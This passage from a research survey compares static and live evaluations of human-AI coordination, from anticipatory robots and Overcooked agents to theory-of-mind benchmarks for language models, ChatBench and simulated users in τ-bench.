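Several of these measures go back to an experiment in Hoffman and Breazeal's *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency* (2007). A person and a simulated robot built ten carts together. The person brought parts to a workbench, and the robot fetched the tool that joined them. A reactive version of the robot waited to see which parts arrived. An anticipatory version counted how often each tool had been needed after each stage of assembly, and fetched a tool early if the time it was likely to save was worth the risk.

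A simplified case shows how it weighed the risk. Suppose that every tool is $d$ steps from the bench and from the other tools, and that the next part will arrive in $h$ steps, where $h$ is less than $2d$. Fetching and using the right tool takes $2d+2$ steps. After a wrong guess, the robot has to put the tool back and fetch another, for a total of $5d+4$. If $p$ is the probability that the guess is right, fetching early is faster on average when

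$$p(2d+2)+(1-p)(5d+4)<h+2d+2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>1-\frac{h}{3d+2}$$

With $d=100$ and $h=150$, the robot should act on any guess that is more than about 50% likely to be right. If the part will arrive in only 30 steps, waiting wastes little time, so the robot should act only on a guess that is at least about 90% likely to be right. The robot therefore has to predict both the partner's next action and when it will happen.

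Thirty-two people each worked with one version of the robot, and the timing results cover 27 of them. Participants' fastest carts took significantly less time with the anticipatory robot. Their average time per cart and their time on the tenth cart were also shorter, but not significantly so at the 5% level.

People's opinions differed more clearly. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the anticipatory robot's contribution to the team's success at 6.4, compared with 4.9 for the reactive robot. The ratings were 5.7 and 4.1 for its contribution to fluency, and 5.0 and 2.8 for its commitment to the team. Both groups had about equally high trust in the robot to do the right thing. Several people with the reactive robot complained that it didn't anticipate them, although nobody had told them that it might.

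The fluency measures help explain the ratings. Both partners were moving 32% of the time with the anticipatory robot and 23% with the reactive one. The total delay per cart between the person putting down a part and the robot using its tool was about 10 seconds with the anticipatory robot and 15 seconds with the reactive one. In the second half of the session, once the robot had learned the person's routine, the delays were about 7 and 14 seconds. Human idle time did not differ significantly.

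Hoffman and Breazeal suspect that ten carts were too few for a clear gain in average speed. Some people noticed the robot changing and tried different building orders to find out what it was doing, which made them harder to predict. People also kept changing their strategy because the screen showed a record time that only a well-adapted team could match.

Anticipation clearly saved time in a later experiment, *Anticipatory robot control for efficient human-robot collaboration* (2016). Its robot tracked where people looked, predicted what they would request and started before they asked. It responded and finished the task an average of 2.5 seconds faster than a robot that waited for the request. Gaze reveals a choice before the person acts on it, so this robot didn't have to learn a routine first, as the cart-building robot did.

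The link between fluency measures and people's opinions of fluency is less settled. *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 study in which Hoffman showed people videos of simulated teams. Human idle time and functional delay correlated with how fluent the teams seemed, but robot idle time and concurrent activity did not. Surprisingly, more human idle time went with higher fluency ratings, and Hoffman speculated that viewers saw the waiting as a chance to rest.

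Weiss and colleagues repeated the test with videos of a real robot and about 50 viewers per measure. For most of their eight survey statements, the evidence was against any effect of timing. The clearest exception was that viewers considered the team more fluent when both partners were active for 49% of the time instead of 28%. The Bayes factor was 18.5, meaning that the ratings were 18.5 times as likely if the timing mattered as if it didn't. For functional delay, the overall tests gave Bayes factors of at most about 1.5, which is very weak evidence. One comparison between two videos gave stronger evidence (a Bayes factor of 6.9) that viewers considered the robot less cooperative when the delay was longer.

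These results don't contradict the cart experiment, because watching a video is different from standing at the workbench waiting for a tool. But they mean that finding a shorter delay can't replace asking people what they thought of their partner.

### Showing people the agent's next moves

Coordination also depends on whether the person can anticipate the agent. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network to predict an Overcooked agent's next three actions from records of its play. During the game, arrows on the screen showed the person where the agent was likely to go.

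The researchers split 87 people into groups that saw the predictions, random arrows or no arrows. Everyone played with a self-play agent and a fictitious co-play agent in five kitchens. The predictions raised scores significantly in four of the kitchens, with both types of agent. Random arrows had no noticeable effect on scores, so the benefit came from the information rather than the display. The random arrows serve the same purpose as the shuffled forecasts in the shuffled-forecast test, except that they are shown to the person instead of given to the agent.

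People who saw the real predictions felt better able to tell what the agent intended, but they were no more satisfied with it. The evidence for higher scores may be weaker than the reported significance suggests, because the overall tests appear to treat each game as independent even though each person played ten.

Wang and colleagues also report the predictor's accuracy both in test games between artificial agents and in the games with people:

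| Kitchen | Self-play agent, artificial partners | Self-play agent, people | Co-play agent, artificial partners | Co-play agent, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 79.4% | 82.3% | 89.5% | 86.6% |
| Double Rings | 70.9% | 61.8% | 87.6% | 78.3% |
| Double Counters | 73.7% | 65.8% | 85.4% | 76.5% |
| Matrix | 76.1% | 60.4% | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Clear Division | 73.4% | 77.9% | 91.4% | 83.1% |

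Accuracy fell in seven of the ten comparisons (the paper counts eight). Average accuracy dropped from 74.7% to 69.6% for the self-play agent and from 86.2% to 80.3% for the co-play agent. The agents' policies had not changed, but people led the agents into situations that the artificial partners hadn't. So even forecasts of a fixed program need to be tested with the partners it will meet.

### When both partners try to read each other

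*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied a kitchen game in which an agent tried to infer a person's habits while the person tried to understand the agent. The agent combined the language model GPT-4o mini with a rule-based program. One version reviewed the person's behaviour every 75 steps of a 500-step game, wrote a short description of their habits and adjusted its plans, while the other version could not do this. Each of the 68 people in the final data played three games with each version.

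The ability to infer habits did not significantly change team scores. In the group without messages, for example, the average best score was 181 with it and 177 without it. But people felt that the agent with this ability understood them better ($p<0.001$), even though nobody told them which version they were playing with. They based this judgment mostly on whether the agent's actions complemented their own.

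Before the human study, the researchers had tested both versions with a scripted teammate. The agent averaged 136 points with the ability and 115.5 without it. They considered this conclusive, but each average comes from only ten games, and the difference is about 1.6 times its standard error. The gain with the scripted teammate may have been partly luck, so it isn't certain that a real benefit was lost when the agent played with people.

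The experiment also varied who could send messages. Teams in which both sides could send them had the lowest scores. Most people sent less than one message per game, and many said that messages added to their workload or were hard to follow while cooking. Asking people questions about their partner during a real-time game would cause the same problem.

### Choosing a test partner

Every test partner cheaper than a person leaves something out. The table shows what each kind preserves:

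| Test partner | Reaction to the agent | Signalling | Learning | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | None | Shows the recorded person's signals but cannot respond to the agent's | Only what the person learned about the original partner | Original timing, which the agent can't affect |
| Fixed policy without memory | Responds to the current situation | Only signals visible in the current situation | None | Only if the designers add human-like delays |
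| Policy that reads the game's history | Responds to the whole game so far | Can follow conventions from its training | Can adjust within a game, but only in ways it learned in training | Only if the designers add human-like delays |
| Simulator that learns | Responds, and changes with experience | Can pick up new conventions if designed to | Yes, though perhaps not as people do | Only if the designers add human-like delays |
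| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most Overcooked clones are fixed policies without memory, while the Hanabi proxies take the game's history as input. Neither kind learns from one game to the next. A simulator that learned between games could test whether an agent's habits are easy to pick up, but researchers would first have to show that it learns at a human pace and makes the mistakes people make. Conversation researchers face the same question about how closely their simulated users match real people.

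Sarkar and colleagues wrote human-like test partners by hand for a simple game in which two players try to meet on a line. They considered this infeasible for Overcooked, partly because people adapt to their partners in unpredictable ways, so they recruited people instead.

### Order, cost and repeatability

People who play with several agents get better at the game as they go, and habits that suited the first agent may cause collisions with the second. Varying the order spreads these effects across the agents but doesn't remove them.

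Wang and colleagues alternated which agent came first from kitchen to kitchen, but everyone played the kitchens in the same order. Clear Division, the one where predictions didn't help, came last. The researchers point out that its layout suggests an obvious split of the work, which leaves little to predict. But by then people had also played eight games with the same two agents and may no longer have needed the arrows. Because the order was fixed, the study can't separate these two explanations.

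A between-subjects design, in which each person meets only one condition, avoids such carry-over but needs more people. If people's scores with two agents have correlation $\rho$, a between-subjects study needs $2/(1-\rho)$ times as many people to estimate the difference between the agents as precisely as a study in which everybody plays with both. When $\rho$ is 0.5, for example, that means 80 people instead of 20. Ratings can also become less sensitive. Wang and colleagues noticed that people who saw only random arrows often gave them a middling score, perhaps because they had nothing to compare them with.

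For tests of learning, the between-subjects design is usually worth the extra participants it requires, since someone who has adapted to one agent is no longer a beginner when they play with the next. When a study does use several agents per person, the first game with each agent is worth analyzing separately. Choosing each person's best score, as Zhang and colleagues did in the burger kitchen to reduce the effect of practice, leaves out the early games in which the partners were still misreading each other.

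Studies with human participants also lose data. Zhang and colleagues recruited 80 people for about 20 minutes each, paid them 50 yuan plus bonuses, and excluded 12 for incomplete data or passive play. Researchers should set exclusion rules in advance, because a participant who stops cooperating may be reacting to a bad partner.

Programmed partners are far easier to use repeatedly than human ones. Wen and colleagues ran each agent 32 times per condition, using eight versions of each game and four random seeds for the language model. Researchers can also start two versions of an agent from the same position with the same partner, which is impossible with a person who remembers the first attempt.

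Recordings and programmed partners are therefore the sensible choice early in development, when designers may have hundreds of versions to compare. Recordings can reveal a forecaster that is worse than a simple rule. Programmed partners, used in real time, can reveal an agent that blocks the aisle, answers too late or never detects a change in its partner's habits. Designers can then run a small pilot with people to check whether the tests with programmed partners ranked the agents correctly. If they didn't, more games with the same programs will make the ranking more precise but won't correct it.

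## Language models: questions about minds, live users and simulated users

Most tests of whether a language model understands other minds are static, like the recordings used to test models of kitchen partners. The model reads a story and answers a question about one of the characters.

### A story question and its live counterpart

Researchers have mostly adapted these tests from ones that psychologists use with children. The best known is the Sally–Anne test. In a kitchen version, Maya leaves a clean dish on the counter and goes to the storeroom. While she is away, Tom moves the dish to a shelf. The question is where Maya will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the counter, because Maya doesn't know that Tom moved the dish.

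In the live counterpart, the model plays Tom. It has moved the dish, the soup is ready and Maya is on her way back. The model could carry the dish to her, put it back on the counter or tell her where it is. The best choice depends on how far away she is and what else needs doing, and the choice will change what Maya believes and where she goes. After a few rounds, she may learn that her partner tidies dishes away and check the shelf first, in which case it would be wrong to predict that she will look on the counter.

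The story test leaves all of this out. The model is not a participant, the question specifies whose belief matters, and the model's answer does not affect what happens. *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 21 papers on theory of mind in language models. Twelve of them made the model a passive observer, and only three made it an active participant. Some tests, such as *FANToM* (2023), use conversations instead of stories, but the model still answers questions about other people's exchanges.

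In 2023, some researchers suggested that theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in language models, based on the models' high scores on story tests. *ToMBench* (2024) describes the main objection as the "Clever Hans" problem, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. A model may likewise be responding to patterns in the wording. Trivial changes to a story can make models fail. Wang and colleagues add that decades-old tests may be in the models' training data.

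### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish two abilities. *Literal theory of mind* is the ability to predict what another agent will do, and *functional theory of mind* is the ability to adapt to that agent. They measure the first by the share of the partner's moves that a model predicts correctly. They measure the second by regret, the reward that the model loses over $T$ rounds compared with the best response to the same partner:

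$$\Delta_{\text{functional}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*}-r_t\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the model's reward in round $t$ and $r_t^{*}$ is the reward from the best response.

Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that makes the same move every time. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner that always plays rock, the best response is paper, which earns 1 point per round. Choosing at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 point per round.

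The table shows results for several models and for a simple program that learns by counting moves and trying out replies. The last column is the regret each player would have had by always choosing the best reply to its own prediction.

| Player | Partner | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | Same move every time | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
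| Llama 2 70B | Same move every time | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Same move every time | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Same move every time | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | Same move every time | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |
| Simple program | Tit-for-tat | 93.0% | 0.224 | 0.105 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | Tit-for-tat | 38.6% | 0.906 | 0.921 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2 70B predicted nearly every move its opponent made but played little better than chance. Predicting "rock" after a long run of rocks is easy for a language model because it is trained to continue sequences. To choose paper, the model must also use that prediction to work out which move wins.

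Riemer and colleagues found the same gap in two other games. In the battle of the sexes, the players want to make the same choice, but each prefers a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Mixtral predicted more than 97% of its partner's moves in both games, yet its regret was about ten times what it would have been if it had followed its predictions. Akata, Schulz and colleagues had earlier found, in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), that GPT-4 failed to adopt the simple convention of taking turns in the battle of the sexes.

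Even when told its partner's next move, Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.238 points per round at rock-paper-scissors, compared with 0.083 for the simple program, which had to learn everything from play. The model's regret fell to 0.103 when the prompt also stressed maximising reward and left out the table of payoffs. Part of the problem may therefore have been long prompts rather than reasoning about the partner.

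The DeepSeek model, the only reasoning model in the table, reversed the pattern. It played very well against the partner with a fixed move but predicted that partner's moves much less accurately than the older models did. In rock-paper-scissors with a tit-for-tat partner, whose moves depend on the other player's earlier moves, it predicted and played badly. With such a partner, it did very well in the battle of the sexes and very badly in the prisoner's dilemma.

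### Two claims, and what newer models change

When interpreting results like these, people often merge the claim that language models cannot adapt to a partner with the claim that a static test does not measure this ability. The first is about particular models, so a better model could refute it, but the second is about the test and could be true even if every current model adapted well. The DeepSeek result supports the second claim, because a poor prediction score would have hidden the model's skill against the fixed partner.

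*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the first claim. In the study, people and language models played rock-paper-scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored higher than the 172 people in the analysis at every level, and it was the only player whose scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated. DeepSeek's chat model scored lower than people did. People had only three seconds per move, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done with more time to think. The game paused until the models moved, unlike the real-time kitchens in which slow language models struggled.

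Sohail and colleagues also used an inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The models played the employee. Some first had to predict the employer's choice:

| Model | Score without a prediction | Score with a prediction first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
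| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |

GPT-5 scored 26.6 without having to state a prediction, and people averaged about 27. Sohail and colleagues attribute the gains from the prompt to better reasoning about the opponent, but two of the three models improved without predicting better than chance. Without the prompt, DeepSeek chose to work in only 1.4% of rounds, which made it easy to exploit. The prompt may have helped mainly by getting DeepSeek to vary its choices.

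A higher score is therefore weak evidence that a model understands its opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested this directly with a hide-and-seek game between a model and programs whose beliefs the researchers could read exactly. In each round, both players choose one of two places, and the seeker wins if the choices match.

Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on good moves greatly improved its play in both roles against the opponent it had trained with. But on recorded games, its forecasts of the opponent's choice were worse than saying "50%" every time, with an average squared error of 0.131 compared with 0.052. Both results are possible because choosing a move only requires knowing whether the probability is above or below 50%. If the opponent has a 55% chance of going left, a forecast of 95% leads to the correct move despite its squared error of 0.16. A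 forecast of 50% has an error of only 0.0025 but gives no reason to prefer either side.

Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, on 54 decisions in recorded games. It chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and 96.3% of the time when the researchers supplied the true belief. GPT-5.4 could therefore use information about the opponent, which Llama 3 had difficulty doing in the other games, but it was much less reliable at inferring that information from play. Language models in Hanabi were similarly better at following a written convention than at working one out. The test covered only six games, and a simple rule could also have turned the supplied belief into the right choice.

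### Better story scores, little change in conversation

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four methods that raise models' scores on static tests. If those tests measured what matters in conversation, the methods should also make models more helpful. Two of the methods are prompts, one to work out what the user may need next ("foresee and reflect") and one to consider what the user knows and wants ("perspective-taking"). The other two train the model on story questions, by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning. The researchers rewrote the stories in the first person to bring them closer to conversation.

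They applied the methods to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, but could not use reinforcement learning on GPT-4o. On a set of 1,200 story questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 49.0% to between 50.7% and 52.0%, and Llama's rose from 33.5% to between 37.5% and 38.8%. On a second set, reinforcement learning raised Llama's accuracy from 60.5% to 80.6%, but perspective-taking slightly lowered both models' scores. GPT-4o therefore had only a small improvement on static questions that could carry over to live interaction.

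The conversation tests covered nine kinds of task. In the goal-oriented ones, a simulated user wanted help with document editing, code, or questions about maths, physics or morality. None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement on these tasks. GPT-4o's overall accuracy on the questions changed by less than 0.6 percentage points, and all four Llama versions did slightly worse than the original. Llama's accuracy on the physics questions fell by a statistically significant 6.6 points after supervised fine-tuning.

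The gains that carried over were in counselling and emotional support. Both prompts raised GPT-4o's overall counselling score from 7.37 to 7.58, with clear improvements in listening and empathy. Perspective-taking also helped Llama, but the two training methods made it worse in some respects. Reinforcement learning, which had produced the largest gain on story questions, lowered Llama's ethics scores by 0.35 and 0.40 on the two datasets, among the largest declines in conversation.

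Gong and colleagues then recruited 100 people, who each chose a personal topic, such as a job crisis or academic pressure. In each of three rounds, they ranked anonymous replies from the different versions of one model, and the conversation continued from the reply they ranked highest.

People showed no significant preference between the versions. Kendall's $W$, which measures agreement between people's rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.015 for GPT-4o ($p=0.52$) and 0.004 for Llama ($p=0.94$). People may have hardly noticed the differences, or they may have noticed them but disagreed about which reply was better. The Llama version trained by reinforcement learning came first in 11.3% of rankings, compared with 19.2% for the original.

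In the study with people, each conversation followed the participant's favourite reply, so no version had to continue from its own earlier replies. The study would therefore hardly show an advantage that builds up over a conversation, such as the benefit of asking a good question early on. Only about 50 people saw each model family, too few to rule out a modest preference. The study also didn't include goal-oriented tasks, so the finding that the methods don't help with those comes from simulated users.

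The person's own theory of mind may also matter. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that signs of theory of mind in people's prompts predicted how well they did with an AI system, but not how well they did alone. People whose prompts showed more of these signs also received better responses from the model. These findings are correlational, but they fit the evidence from Overcooked that people do much of the adapting.

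### The same questions with and without a person

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of a static test with live use, though it measures how well models answer questions, not how well they predict people. It uses 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard test for language models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered each question 50 times on their own. People then answered the same questions, either alone or after a conversation with one of the models.

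In one condition, people went straight to the model, and in the other they first tried the question by themselves. The main study had 650 participants, who received a small bonus for each correct answer. The published dataset, which includes pilot studies, contains 7,336 conversations.

On their own, GPT-4o and Llama differed by an average of 25 percentage points. The difference between people using GPT-4o and people using Llama was only 9 points when they used the model from the start, and 5 points when they tried the question themselves first. Trying a question first probably makes people less dependent on the model's answer.

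The gap shrank because people lowered the stronger model's results and often improved on the weaker one's. People using GPT-4o were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%.

Most of the harm came from what people asked the model. For example, one question gives four numbers and asks which of them could not round to 500. Someone who asks the model only which numbers round to 500 may get a correct reply that doesn't settle the question. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the person gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right by itself. The model stated the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, so people had ignored good advice in a minority of cases. In the other conversations, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer.

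Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern that the static test assumes, in which the person copies the question almost exactly, the model answers and the person submits that answer. A model's accuracy on a question when answering alone correlated at about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. If people's results had come from the same distribution as the model's, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94, below 1 only because of sampling error.

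### Training a simulated user on real conversations

Recruiting people for every new model is expensive, so Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to play the user. The simulated user receives a question and writes an opening message. After each reply, it either sends another message or submits an answer. A real conversation with $k$ user messages gives $k+1$ training examples, one for each message and one for the final answer.

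The researchers trained the simulator on conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. They trained it with teacher forcing, but in the test it held whole conversations by itself.

The table shows how closely three methods matched the accuracy of real people on each test question:

| Method | Correlation, people using GPT-4o | Correlation, people using Llama |
|---|---|---|
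| Model answers alone | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulator was worse than having no user. It rarely made the mistakes people make and greatly overestimated how well people would do. Training on real conversations helped a lot, although for Llama the trained simulator was only slightly better than using the model's answers alone.

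Chang and colleagues report a best correlation of 0.63, although their results for Llama reach 0.65. They don't establish why the correlation isn't higher. Some of the shortfall is noise, because the comparison includes questions with as few as five human answers. But their estimate of 0.88 to 0.94 for sampling error suggests that noise is not the main cause. The simulator also uses one model to represent hundreds of people with different knowledge, and that model may already contain the answer its simulated users are supposed to be looking for.

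### Replacing a simulated customer with 451 people

Tests of AI agents often use simulated users. In τ-bench, for example, a customer-service agent handles flight bookings or shop orders while a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

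They combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four compare behaviour: communication style, how information is shared, clarification and reactions to errors. For each feature, such as the share of short messages, the score is

$$\text{Dice}=100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

where $M$ is the simulator's value and $H$ is the human value. The other two measures compare how often the agent succeeds and how users rate it. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

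When GPT-4o simulated users, only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a Dice score of about 7. It was polite in 49.0% of messages, while people were polite in 15.3%. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once, whereas people often began with a vague request. When something went wrong, people complained more, and simulators were more likely to politely try another approach.

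These habits make the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators produced higher success rates than people did. Four models built specially to simulate users or human-like behaviour produced lower rates, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the task instructions.

A simulator that communicates unrealistically might still be useful for estimating an agent's success rate, though. GPT-4o had one of the lower scores for communication style, but its average error in reproducing the agent's success rate across levels of difficulty was 0.096, compared with 0.081 between groups of people.

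Simulators are less useful for ratings. GPT-5.1, which Zhou and colleagues examined in detail, rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the scale's range. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for task success. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one.

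### When a simulator changes the ranking of agents

A simulator that inflates every agent's score by 10 points doesn't change their ranking, but one that inflates some scores more than others can. Suppose Agent A succeeds 90% of the time when customers give all the details at once but 50% when it has to ask for them, while Agent B succeeds 80% and 70% of the time, respectively.

| Customers | Share who give all details at once | Agent A | Agent B |
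|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 90% | 86% | 79% |
| Real | 40% | 66% | 74% |

The simulation favours A, but real customers would do better with B.

Zhou and colleagues couldn't measure how often this happens, because people in their study used only one agent. *GAUGE* (2026) found that evaluation with simulated users ranked agents well overall but was unreliable when two candidates were nearly equal. Developers often have to compare nearly equal candidates when deciding whether to release a new version.

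In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the user. Simulators understated agents' success on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones, so the errors could cancel out and leave the overall average correct. They were also least accurate at simulating speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An agent chosen by simulation might therefore work less well for some groups of users than its test results suggest.

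### The case for simulated users

Supporters of simulation can point first to cost and speed, since a simulator can run thousands of conversations overnight. In the main ChatBench study, paying 650 participants a base of $5 each cost at least $3,250, and they tested only two models.

Simulated users also make experiments repeatable, as programmed partners do in games. Zhou and colleagues criticize simulators but consider them valuable for fast experiments and broad comparisons. They suggest following up with human users on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, then reporting whether the ranking holds.

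The third argument is that simulators can improve. The gain from training on ChatBench supports this, at least for new questions of the same kind. Improving them by prompting looks harder. Zhou and colleagues told one simulator about the differences they had found and asked it to behave more like a person. Some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its error in reproducing success rates rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Their four specialised simulators also did poorly, but none had trained on conversations from this benchmark. Training on a separate collection of human customer-service conversations remains untested there.

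Even a well-trained simulator needs to be checked again as the systems around it change. *GAUGE* recommends repeating the comparison between the simulator and people whenever the test's configuration changes, rather than on a fixed schedule.
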